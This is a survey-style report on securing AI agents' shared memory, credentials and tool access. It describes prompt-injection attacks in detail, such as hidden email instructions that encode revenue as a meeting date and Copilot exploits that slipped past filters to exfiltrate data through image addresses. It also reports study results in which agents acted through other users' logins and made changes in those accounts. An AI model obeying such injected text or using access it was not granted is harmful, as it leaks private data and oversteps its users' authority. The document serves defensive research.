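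Deleting every derived record can destroy a lot of useful memory. The survey describes LinEra, a system that makes derived memories unreadable when someone deletes any of their sources. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked from four messages at a time. The lower figure is expected, because a memory with four sources has a 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, chance of losing at least one. Accuracy on later questions fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with session summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-message windows. Short windows should also help with permissions, because a summary with fewer sources inherits fewer restrictions.

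Deleting a fact and all its copies may still leave enough evidence to reconstruct it. *MemLeak* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), which is unrelated to Mudgal and colleagues' study of the same name, tested this by deleting facts about invented people and then trying to recover them. Direct questions recovered fewer than 1% of the facts from systems that actually deleted entries, but 17.0% when the model was only told to forget and the history stayed in its context. Other text about the same person revealed 18.3% of deleted facts, and that person's remaining photographs revealed 12.0%. A broader deletion that looked for related images cut recovery from photographs to 2.0%, but it also removed 21.0% of the images the user meant to keep.

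These facts concerned one person's data, and the test counted any successful inference as a failure. That is a demanding standard for a company, but it is a useful warning, because Carol's hotel booking in the rival's home town may still reveal the plan after her note is gone.

### Wrong answers without a leak

Shared memory can harm users even when they are authorized to read it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. In their opening example, one user asks a hospital database agent to count last year's patients and specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores the exchange. When another user later asks for last year's count, meaning the calendar year, the agent applies the stored definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

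They wrote 34 such conventions, each reasonable for the person who introduced it, and paired each with up to three related tasks from other users. They kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without the stored convention, and ran each pair three times. All tests used GPT-4o. On two sets of hospital records, MIMIC-III and eICU, they tested an agent that stores past questions with the code that answered them. In a simulated Slack workspace, they tested an agent that keeps a shared conversation.

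The cleaning step used a model to rewrite each exchange before storage, keeping the reusable content and removing personal preferences and local definitions. If the model couldn't separate the two, the step stored nothing from that exchange.

| Test | What the agent stored | Contaminated runs, raw storage | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Conversation | 57% | 6% |
| eICU | Questions and code | 71% | 33% |
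| MIMIC-III | Questions and code | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked on Slack because it removed the sentence that contained the convention. In the hospital tests, the convention often remained in the stored code. A rule such as rounding appears in one identifiable place in a program, and cleaning reduced the contamination rate for this type of rule from 67% to 7% on eICU. On MIMIC-III, whose tables are harder to combine, the agent copied old code more often, and the rate for the same type of rule fell only from 69% to 47%. Conventions that shaped the whole procedure were the hardest to remove, with rates falling from 64% to 50% on eICU and from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

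On eICU with raw storage, 98% of the failures were wrong answers, which a user could easily accept, and 2% were missing answers. Errors on Slack could be just as hard to notice. After one user agreed that the #general channel was for official announcements, the agent posted another user's survey in #random, which halved the survey's reach.

The results show that an agent can readily treat one person's preference as a rule for everyone. The rates of 57% to 71% don't measure how often this contamination happens in ordinary offices, because Yang, Li and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors and chose later tasks related to those conventions. They overstate the results by calling them evidence of a prevalent failure, and models newer than GPT-4o may behave differently.

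The rates also don't measure how well data is kept secret. In the "last year" example, the harm was a wrong count, not the exposure of patient data. An accurate answer can still be a leak, as when Bob receives Alice's correct salary. Hughes's blog post *57-71% of AI agents leak data between users. Here's what to do* confuses wrong answers with leaks. It attributes the range to a survey by the memory company Mem0, but the numbers match the contamination study's exactly and almost certainly come from it.

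A permission filter doesn't stop contamination, because the later user may be entitled to read the stored convention. Each memory entry therefore needs to specify where it applies, such as "applies to Bob's monthly report", as well as who can read it. The software can then ask before applying the entry elsewhere. Yang, Li and colleagues also suggest generating new code from a cleaned description instead of reusing the old program.

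Lineage can also help here by showing when two departments use the same name for figures they calculate differently. One team may count a customer as lost after 60 days without an order, and another after 90. The simplest detector in Sangaraju and Vissa's study caught all 28 real conflicts among 43 test pairs, but only because it flagged every pair. Someone would have to review the other 15 pairs, which were harmless threshold changes.

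### Secrets spread across harmless entries

Checking entries one at a time can also miss private information that emerges only when entries are combined. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory entry in a later session shows that the code refers to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Together, the records reveal where and when the user is going for counselling. If the user later asks for a packing list, the assistant may mention the counselling to whoever receives the list.

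Their benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases of this kind. In each, the sessions together reveal a sensitive fact that no single session reveals and that the later task doesn't require. They tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a case as disclosed when at least two of three answers stated the complete secret. The disclosure rate was between 5.9% and 13.9% for the six memory systems, 22.9% when the model received the full history, and zero when it received no history.

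LangMem had the lowest rate mainly because it lost relevant details more often than the other systems. It passed all of them to the model in only 60.2% of trials. When it did, the model stated the complete secret in 13.8% of its answers, within the range of 10.8% to 14.4% for all six systems.

MemJoin tests one user's memory rather than leaks between users, but the same problem could arise in a shared store. Suppose one company-wide entry says that "Juniper" needs legal review by May, another says that a Juniper meeting will be held at a rival's headquarters, and a third says that Juniper will double next year's orders. Bob may read all three, so each entry passes its ACL check, but the assistant can combine them and tell him that Juniper is an acquisition. Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge the same gap in their lineage test, which considers one result at a time.

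No permission lookup can list every revealing combination in advance. The company can keep sensitive projects in a separate memory, including their routine details, and set entries to expire when the work ends. It can also add a probabilistic check on what the assistant recalls. *HEAMS* (2026) tested one in which a model examines each retrieved memory and passes on sensitive information only when the task clearly needs it. With the full history in context, an agent shared 50.78% of the private details it should have withheld, compared with 1.20% when it had no memory. The check greatly reduced leakage and made the agent slightly less helpful. However, it examines memories one at a time, so it may pass each of the Juniper entries even though they are revealing in combination.

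### What a shared memory is worth

Giving every employee a private memory and sharing nothing would be the simplest protection, but each assistant would have to learn the same procedures separately. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of sharing with a system called ShareMem, which pools experience of how to do tasks but stores each user's preferences separately. For example, a shared entry might tell the assistant to look up a traveller's seating preference before booking, while Alice's preference for an aisle seat stays in her own memory.

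Compared with private experience alone, sharing experience between users raised the success rate for steps in web tasks by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points across four models. Average success on personalised service tasks rose by about 1.8 points, and coding scores rose by 0.16 to 2.91 points. The gains were largest where a user had little relevant experience. Pooling preferences as well gave lower average scores than ShareMem on the service and coding tasks for all four models, even when labels marked the preferences as other people's. On the coding tasks, three of the four models scored lower with everything pooled than with only their own user's preferences, though one of them only slightly.

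These tests measured task success, not leaks. A model decides which values to remove before an experience enters the shared pool, and it could miss a client's name or a confidential price. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, found that a hybrid memory with a shared store raised task completeness from 58.9% to 65.5% and roughly halved the messages that agents had to send each other. But the rate at which information became visible where it shouldn't have been rose from 11.0% to 36.5%, mostly through the shared store. With private memory alone, the rate was 10.1%. Instructions about privacy didn't remove the problem.

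A team whose members are all allowed to read the same files can probably share a memory to save work, provided that each entry states where it applies. Across departments, a gain of a few percentage points does not justify a large increase in exposure, so a company can limit sharing to procedures that a person has reviewed, as it would review a new handbook page.

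## Limiting the accounts and tools an AI agent can use

Agents also log in to databases, mailboxes and payment systems, where they can change records as well as read them. The account they use determines what they can do there.

### The confused deputy

An agent that uses a service account to fetch the salary table from the HR database for Bob is a confused deputy, a program with wide access acting for someone with narrow access. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) credits the term to a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy and points out that the problem can occur without an attacker. The agent may not always follow an instruction to refuse questions about pay. If the database receives Bob's verified identity instead of the service account's, it can apply the same rule as when he logs in himself.

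### Three kinds of access

Suppose the service account can open 50,000 records and Bob's own login can open 2,000. Bob asks the agent to list Dan's past orders, which requires opening 12 records.

| What the agent uses | Records it can open | How long a stolen copy works | Who appears in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | 50,000 | Until someone changes the password | The service account |
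| Bob's full access | 2,000 | Until his session ends or someone revokes it | Bob, even when the agent acted |
| Short-lived token for Bob, the purchasing tool and this task | 12, if the token names the supplier | A few minutes | Bob, the agent and the task |

An access token is a temporary digital pass, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes. If the agent has the same access as Bob, it can't read the salary table for him, because he can't read it himself. But an agent that only has to list orders could then also delete his files or email the price list to Dan, and a hidden instruction in one of Dan's emails could trigger either action. The short-lived token removes most of this unneeded access.

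Some older systems accept only one account for all software. The company can then put a small program in front of the database to check Bob's permission before using the shared account. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the database. Service accounts are also reasonable for jobs that serve no particular person, such as refreshing a search index, as long as each job has its own account with only the access it needs.

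### Delegated access step by step

The Model Context Protocol has rules for obtaining such tokens, and its latest version came out on 28 July 2026. By then, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to a service without handing over a password. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), Bob's request would go through these steps:

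1. The agent's software, called the client, contacts the purchasing tool's server without a token. The server refuses the request. Its reply points to the right login service and should list the permissions needed, called scopes, such as "orders:read".
2. The client creates a one-time secret and opens a login page for Bob. Its request names the purchasing server, so that the login service can issue a token for that server only.
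3. Bob signs in and agrees. The login service returns a short code, and the client checks that the code came from the service it had contacted. This check works only if the service identifies itself, which the rules recommend but don't yet require.
4. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, in a header and never in the web address.
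6. The server verifies the token and runs the query.

The model chooses the tool and the search terms, but it never needs to see the token.

In the last step, the server must verify that the token is valid, hasn't expired, was issued for this server and has scopes that cover the request. It must also look up which orders Bob may read, because "orders:read" allows a kind of action but doesn't specify which records. If the company has 9,000 orders and Bob may read 300, a server that checked only the scope could give him all 9,000.

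The purchasing server may need data from a second service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding Bob's token and requires a separate one. The second token should also represent Bob, because if it belongs to the purchasing server's own account, the confused deputy problem recurs at the second service.

The log should record who asked, which agent acted, the tool and search terms it used, the token's scopes, the identifiers of the records returned, and the name of anyone who approved the action. It shouldn't contain the token itself, because anyone who can read a logged token can use it until it expires. The new version of the protocol also standardises the fields for a trace identifier, which lets an engineer follow one request through every system it reaches (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The user's identity has to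 come from the verified token, because a trace identifier doesn't prove who made the request.

### What the protocol leaves to the company

Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its login steps also don't apply to servers connected to the client by a direct local connection, which take their credentials from the computer's settings. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* warns that a tool server may be unable to identify which user made a request. The login steps solve this problem only when the server uses them and the client logs in on the user's behalf. A company therefore can't assume that a tool separates users just because it supports the protocol.

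Tokens can also gain permissions over time. When a client needs a new scope, the rules recommend that it also request its earlier scopes, so existing functions keep working. If Bob's agent reads orders in the morning, edits contracts at noon and sends email at four, its token may end the day with all three permissions. A company that wants a separate token for each task has to drop the old scopes when a new task starts.

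Anthropic lets an administrator approve a connection once, and staff then get access through their existing login groups. This saves staff from extra logins, but an overly broad approval or a wrong group affects many people at once.

The new version also removes the protocol's own sessions. A server that has to store data between calls, such as a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier to send back later. The server should check that the basket belongs to the user named in the token. Otherwise, Bob could open Alice's basket by supplying its identifier.

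### The Asana exposure

On 4 June 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug in the tool server that connected customers' AI assistants to their Asana data, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025) reports that the bug could have exposed one organisation's data to users in others, and that no outside attack caused it. The data included tasks, comments and uploaded files. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The exposure lasted a month, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*.

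These accounts describe the exposure as limited to each user's permissions, but no user should have had permission to see another company's projects. SANS's *NewsBites*, a security bulletin, explains more clearly that users could see the types of data they were allowed to see, but from other customers, because the server didn't fully enforce access control. A narrower token would not have fixed this unless the server also used it to check which customer each record belonged to.

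### Credentials in an agent's memory

An agent can also gain access to another person's accounts through logins in its memory. In AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 invented users, So and colleagues pooled 763 of the users' logins in one memory and gave the agent the five notes from it that best matched each task. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required, the notes included another user's login. Only giving each user a separate memory store removed this exposure.

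The agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek Flash used them in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described past sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes were worded as facts about the current user.

So and colleagues then designed a stress test with 35 tasks. In each one, they replaced the user's own login for one app with another person's working login, under a heading that presented it as the user's own record. Seven models acted through the other person's account in 28 to 33 of the 35 runs, or 80% to 94%. They changed something in that account in 4 to 15 runs. The study breaks the risk of such a change into three parts:

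Pr(change) = Pr(exposed) × Pr(used, if exposed) × Pr(changed, if used)

For Claude Sonnet 5, this gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or about 43%. The first factor is 1 because the test always supplied the wrong login, so 43% is not an estimate of how often this happens in real companies. But the count leaves out runs in which the agent only read someone's email, which is already a leak.

The agents misused the login in 92 of 305 runs when a note didn't name the login's owner, but in only 1 of 305 when the same note began with "Earlier session for" and the owner's name. Other warnings were less dependable. A tag with the owner's name at the end of the line cut misuse from 28 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Sonnet. Telling Sonnet to use a login only if it belonged to the requester cut misuse from 31 runs to 25.

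The owner's name is still only text, and it can be wrong. When the notes wrongly named the requester as the owner, DeepSeek misused the login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. With a different layout, the counts were 32 and 30. For this reason, So and colleagues treat owner names as a second layer behind access control. A company can avoid most of the problem by keeping credentials outside the model's context, in a protected store that only the client software can open.

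Ordinary tests of whether an agent completes its task can miss this kind of misuse. The agent passed AppWorld's official check in 29 runs where it used someone else's account. One agent bought the right earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### Agents that run unattended, call other agents or serve a group

An agent may work overnight, when Bob isn't available to sign in, so it may hold a refresh token that gets new access tokens without him. The job could then continue with his old access after he changes teams. The login service should check his current permissions at every renewal, and each job should have a named owner and an end date. If the job needs a scope it doesn't have, it should stop and leave a request for someone to review in the morning.

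When Bob's agent asks a finance agent for Dan's payment records, the finance agent can become a confused deputy too. The request should carry Bob's verified identity, and each agent along the way should only be able to narrow the access:

A = P(Bob) ∩ S₁ ∩ S₂

Here A is the set of records available to the task, P(Bob) is the set Bob may read, and S₁ and S₂ are the sets the two agents may use for the task. Even if the finance agent has access to every payment in the company, this rule limits it to those Bob may read. A company can impose the rule on its own agents, but Reid and colleagues point out that the company loses this unilateral control once agents from several organisations work together. If Dan's firm sends an agent, the company should give that agent no more access than it would give Dan.

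In a group chat, reading and acting need different checks. If Alice asks for the salary table in a chat that includes Bob, her token allows the tool to fetch it, but Bob would see the answer. Participant-aware access control therefore has to cover tool results as well as documents. For an action, the software must check that the person requesting it has the authority. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a file, which can be legitimate or an attack depending on who gave it. If Bob types "go ahead" below a payment that needs Carol's approval, the software must recognise that the message came from Bob, not Carol. It must also not use Carol's token for Bob's later requests.

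### When to ask a person

Human approval is the primary defence against harmful agent actions in many systems that use the Model Context Protocol, and often the only one, according to research surveyed by Gaire and colleagues. This relies too much on the person's attention. Suppose Bob's agent asks for approval 50 times a day, and one request in 5,000 is harmful. He will see a harmful request about once every 100 working days, and after approving thousands of harmless ones, he will probably be approving requests without reading them.

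If ordinary permission checks can settle 48 of a reviewer's 50 daily requests, and none of those 48 are harmful, the share of harmful requests among those he sees will rise from one in 5,000 to one in 200. He will also have much more time for each. Reading files with a token that grants only narrow access shouldn't need approval. Approval is more useful for actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people, such as sending data outside the company, paying money, deleting records, changing who may read a file, or running code on live systems.

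The approval request also has to contain enough detail for Bob to make a decision. The protocol maintainers' post gives the example "Delete 3 files?", but Bob would need to know which three. His approval should apply only to that exact action and lapse if the agent changes the files or the recipient. He must also have the authority to approve the action, so he can't approve the release of Alice's salary.

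### Faulty advice at Meta

*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) describes an incident that Meta confirmed in March 2026. An engineer asked an internal agent for help and followed its faulty guidance. The engineer, not the agent, made the harmful change, which for about two hours exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who wouldn't normally have access to it. Meta said that no data left the company.

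The article describes an engineer acting on bad advice, although its headline and a security executive it quotes blame the agent. If that description is right, giving the agent a narrower account would not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer already had the access needed to cause it. The head of a data-security firm says in the article that controls like those his company sells would have prevented or reduced the exposure, but he offers no test of this. A simpler safeguard would be to have the data's owner review any change that opens restricted data to a large group before it takes effect, whether a person or an agent proposed it.

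### The hijacked tool at Binance

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes the events in the company's incident report. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer, then got him to download a coding test that also contained malware.

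On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets.

Other accounts differ on the cause. *Binance breach* (Chowdhary, 2026), published the day after the theft, reported Binance's initial explanation that the attackers had got in through an engineer's laptop. The headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) attributes the hack to employees' "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI. That does not fit easily with Constantin's account, in which the break-ins began with malware and a fake interview. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026) calls the AI tools "compromised", while Constantin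 writes only that the attackers used one. The difference matters because a compromised tool needs repair, whereas a working tool that carried out requests from a hijacked account needs tighter limits on what that account can ask it to do.

*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. Delegated tokens offer less protection in an attack like this, because requests from a hijacked computer carry the engineer's genuine identity. A token that expires in ten minutes would be useless nine days later, but an attacker who still controls the computer may be able to obtain another. Narrow scopes would limit what each token could do. Actions such as large transfers should require a second person's approval on a separate device, because an attacker who controls the engineer's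 laptop can also approve requests on it.

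## Containing instructions hidden in emails and documents

An outsider can influence Carol's AI agent without hijacking her computer, because the agent may read an email from the outsider while using Carol's access.

Suppose Dan emails Carol, and she asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant loads Dan's email into the same context as some of Carol's files. Carol is allowed to read all of these documents, so every permission check passes. But the checks cover only Carol's access, not Dan's. If his email contains instructions, the model may follow them.

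Software can't easily detect that this has happened, because it would have to work out which part of the context led to each action. Siu and colleagues point out that nothing records that link explicitly, so software has to infer it from the workings of a neural network.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker can steal data this way only if the system has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. In his blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant does all three by design, since it reads Carol's files, reads Dan's message and writes to Dan.

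Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, and for narrow jobs this is often practical. An assistant that sorts suppliers' emails doesn't need the finance files, and one that analyses salaries doesn't need outside email or web access.

Stolen data can leave the system in ways that are easy to overlook, and Microsoft describes several. If an answer contains an image, the user's browser fetches it automatically, and the image's address can carry stolen text to the attacker's server. A link does the same once the user clicks it. A tool may be able to write the data to a public website. Even the choice of whether to call a tool reveals one bit of information if the attacker can observe the call.

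### A secret disguised as a meeting date

In Bhatt and colleagues' main example, a project's revenue leaks through an ordinary email reply. An outsider emails the recipient asking them to suggest a day for a meeting. The email also contains hidden instructions for the assistant to look up the project's revenue and use the number of millions as the day of the month.

In the example company, Dan sends this email to Carol. She asks the assistant to draft a reply, and it finds revenue of $7 million in her files and suggests meeting on 7 May. Carol approves the message, and Dan learns the figure from the date.

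She is unlikely to catch this in her review, because the sentence looks normal unless she knows that the date came from a revenue report. An output filter is also unlikely to catch it, since the reply contains no revenue figure or project name. An injection classifier might flag Dan's email before the model reads it, but such classifiers miss some attacks.

A day of the month can take at most 31 values, so one reply carries less than five bits. Three replies can distinguish 31³ = 29,791 values, which is enough for any four-digit number. This would be a slow way to steal a long document, but it would work for a price, a salary or whether a deal is going ahead.

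Bhatt and colleagues describe a similar attack on shared documents. One person hides an instruction in a shared draft, and a coworker later asks the assistant to improve it. The assistant uses files that only the coworker may read, and the first person finds a secret from those files disguised in the new version.

Participant-aware access control would keep the revenue report out of the context unless Carol consented, because Dan isn't allowed to read it. The consent request should name the file because Carol, who has no reason to question a date, might well question why a reply about a meeting needs the revenue report.

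### Three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot

In January 2025, Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, one of several ways researchers have found to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker only had to send an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, its search could bring that email into the context alongside internal files. The email's instructions then made Copilot put private data in the address of an image, which the browser tried to load.

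*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how a malicious email got past several of Copilot's safeguards. The injection classifier missed the email because the instructions in it seemed to be meant for a human reader. The filter that removed outside links didn't recognise every way of writing one. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The email could also stop Copilot from citing it as a source.

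Ravia considers the central fault a "scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. The other failures only determined how the data got out. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft fixed it and said that nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything.

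*EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, calls it the first known use of prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a production AI system. That claim is probably too strong, since Willison had already seen related attacks in a dozen products. The more novel part was that the victim didn't have to click anything or point the assistant at a malicious file.

The next flaw, described in *SearchLeak* (June 2026) by the security company Varonis, required one click. The attacker's instructions were in a link to Microsoft's own site. Opening the link entered them into Copilot's company search, which treated them as the user's request. Copilot could then search the user's mail, calendar and files.

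Two later safeguards also failed. Microsoft's software made images in an answer harmless only after Copilot had finished writing it, but the browser loaded them before then. The list of approved image sites also included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the attacker could use to fetch an outside address.

In its official record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026), Microsoft rated it critical, despite a numerical score of only 6.5, and reported no exploitation. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated the problem but doesn't describe the change. Varonis recommends cleaning each part of an answer before the browser displays it, and taking sites that fetch web addresses for other people off the approved list.

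The August flaw affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that ran the attacker's request as soon as the page opened. Copilot could then read connected services such as Gmail and send out what it found by fetching a web address that contained the data. Separately, a web page that Copilot summarised could add instructions to its permanent memory, where they would remain after the user changed passwords.

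Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released its fixes on 18 August 2026. Microsoft rated it critical, with a score of 8.8, and again reported no exploitation and gave no details of the repair. Varonis presents the flaw as a threat to enterprises, but the United Nations University's *The AI That Ratted Itself Out* distinguishes the affected product from the Copilot sold for work accounts. The danger to a company comes mainly from staff who connect business data to a personal AI assistant.

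EchoLeak and SearchLeak used nearly the same exit, a year apart. Between the two reports, Microsoft wrote that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to block the whole class. Blocking known exits is still worthwhile because it stops particular attacks however the attacker words them. But a large product has many exits, and its designers will probably miss some.

### Labels that follow the data

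In information-flow control, software labels every piece of data, works out the labels of anything made from it, and checks the labels before an action takes effect. Computer scientists have studied the idea since the 1970s, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents.

They use two labels. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and an integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. When the model produces z from x and y, the lists of readers combine as they do for a summary of several files:

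readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.

Suppose Carol asks for a reply to Dan, and the context contains his email and the salary table.

| Text | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Salary table | Alice, Carol | Yes |
| Dan's email | Carol, Dan | No |
| Draft made from both | Carol | No |

Before sending the draft, the software checks that every recipient is on the draft's list of allowed readers. Dan isn't, so the software blocks the message. Disguising a salary as a date wouldn't help him, because the draft's label depends on what the model received, not on the words it wrote. A reply based only on Dan's email would have Carol and Dan as its allowed readers, so the software would let it through.

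To protect against harmful actions, a separate check allows an important action, such as making a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. The recipient check can't replace it, because an instruction to pay the wrong supplier may not reveal any secrets.

Text must be correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted from the start. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted. That would have been a mistake in SearchLeak, where a link put the attacker's words in the victim's search box. Text that comes from a link should stay untrusted until the user has read and confirmed it.

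Simple labelling also makes an agent much less useful. Once Dan's email is in the context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted. If Carol asked the agent to read her email and then pay a different supplier, the software would block the payment.

### How CaMeL and FIDES keep agents useful

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds a plan from Carol's request and then freezes it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the planning model sees only the names of the variables that hold untrusted results. A separate "quarantined" model can read their contents. Dan's email can affect what a variable contains, but it can't add a step to the plan.

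The drawback is that the plan can't depend on what the agent finds. If Carol asks for a summary of Dan's email, the steps are the same whatever he wrote. If she asks the agent to schedule a meeting only if Dan wants one, the right steps depend on his email.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible. It hides a result in a variable only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, and the agent can open the variable later if it accepts tighter limits on its actions. Their design would handle Carol's meeting request in five steps:

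1. The planner fetches Dan's email. The software stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only its name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the email requests a meeting. That model has no tools, and the software restricts its answer to yes or no.
3. The planner reads the answer.
4. If it is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date and participants in a fixed format, and the software stores them in a second variable.
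5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

Dan can still cause a wrong answer or a false date, but he can't give the planner new instructions. The answer in step 2 remains untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for it. Costa and colleagues argue that the exception is reasonable because a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit. They left this feature out of their evaluation because most of the test tasks didn't need it.

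Neither design guarantees that the text itself is accurate. For example, a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. A company can require this text to be trusted too, but then the agent can't pass on summaries of outside emails.

### Attack results and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They combined each task with the attacks designed for its environment and used GPT-4o as the model. After correcting the benchmark's scoring errors, they counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent. With the best probabilistic defence they compared, which removes tools that a task doesn't need, 20 attacks succeeded. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policy checks were off and none when they were on.

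An ordinary agent with the same checks also stopped every attack, so the checks provided the security. Hiding text in variables helped the agent complete more tasks. The table gives the task completion rates when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
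| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent with checks. But FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, compared with about 84% for an unprotected agent, and a company replacing such an agent would notice the drop. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes with variables. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, up from 41% with GPT-4o, so current models may well do better.

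Other tasks failed by design. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy restricts. Better models won't remove this conflict. If Carol wants the agent to pay whatever an invoice says, either she has to confirm the details or they have to match a trusted record.

The result of zero successful attacks also depends on how the fields were labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The test is good evidence that FIDES enforces its labels, but a company doesn't know in advance where every attack will appear.

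The evidence on CaMeL's drawbacks is less detailed. Citing the work on both FIDES and CaMeL, Kolluri and colleagues report a loss of up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo. They add that deterministic defences appear to use more tokens than probabilistic ones, which makes each task more expensive to run.

### Reducing the number of approvals

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these defences because FIDES gets no human help, while the ordinary agent can take any action as if a person had approved it. Many real agents ask for approval before important actions. Information-flow control can make approval unnecessary for actions that comply with the policy, and on AgentDojo even a basic version reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks.

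Their own system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening an untrusted email unless the task requires it. With no human help, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, and it reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no approvals on the web benchmark WASP, but none of the WASP tasks required the plan to depend on untrusted data.

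Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole email as trusted. If a colleague sends Carol a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the email contains hidden text, she may endorse words she can't see, so the approval screen should show all the text the model will receive. Kolluri and colleagues leave out an equivalent shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation.

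Researchers are also trying to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others, which finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that unrelated secrets don't restrict it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two newer systems. NeuroTaint tracks untrusted data through both models and ordinary code, while Agent-Sentry checks whether such data has influenced the sensitive details of a tool call. More precise labels should block fewer harmless actions, but if the software fails to detect a secret's influence, it may let that secret out.

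### Whether covert encoding defeats the labels

Bhatt and colleagues object that the meeting-date attack still works against CaMeL's frozen plan, and that covert encoding can defeat its policies. They are right about the plan, because it already includes every step the attack needs. Carol asked for a reply to Dan, so the plan includes searching her files, writing a draft and sending it.

Their claim about policies is less convincing as a general rule, and they don't report testing it. If the date keeps the revenue report's label, the recipient check will block it. But Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data if either the recipients may read it or the decision to send came from a trusted context. Carol decided to write to Dan, so the disguised figure could pass unless the policy also required the message text to be trusted. A company that wants to stop this attack should check the recipients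 every time.

Carol can also undo the protection by approving the blocked reply, and she probably will unless the warning names the restricted file behind it.

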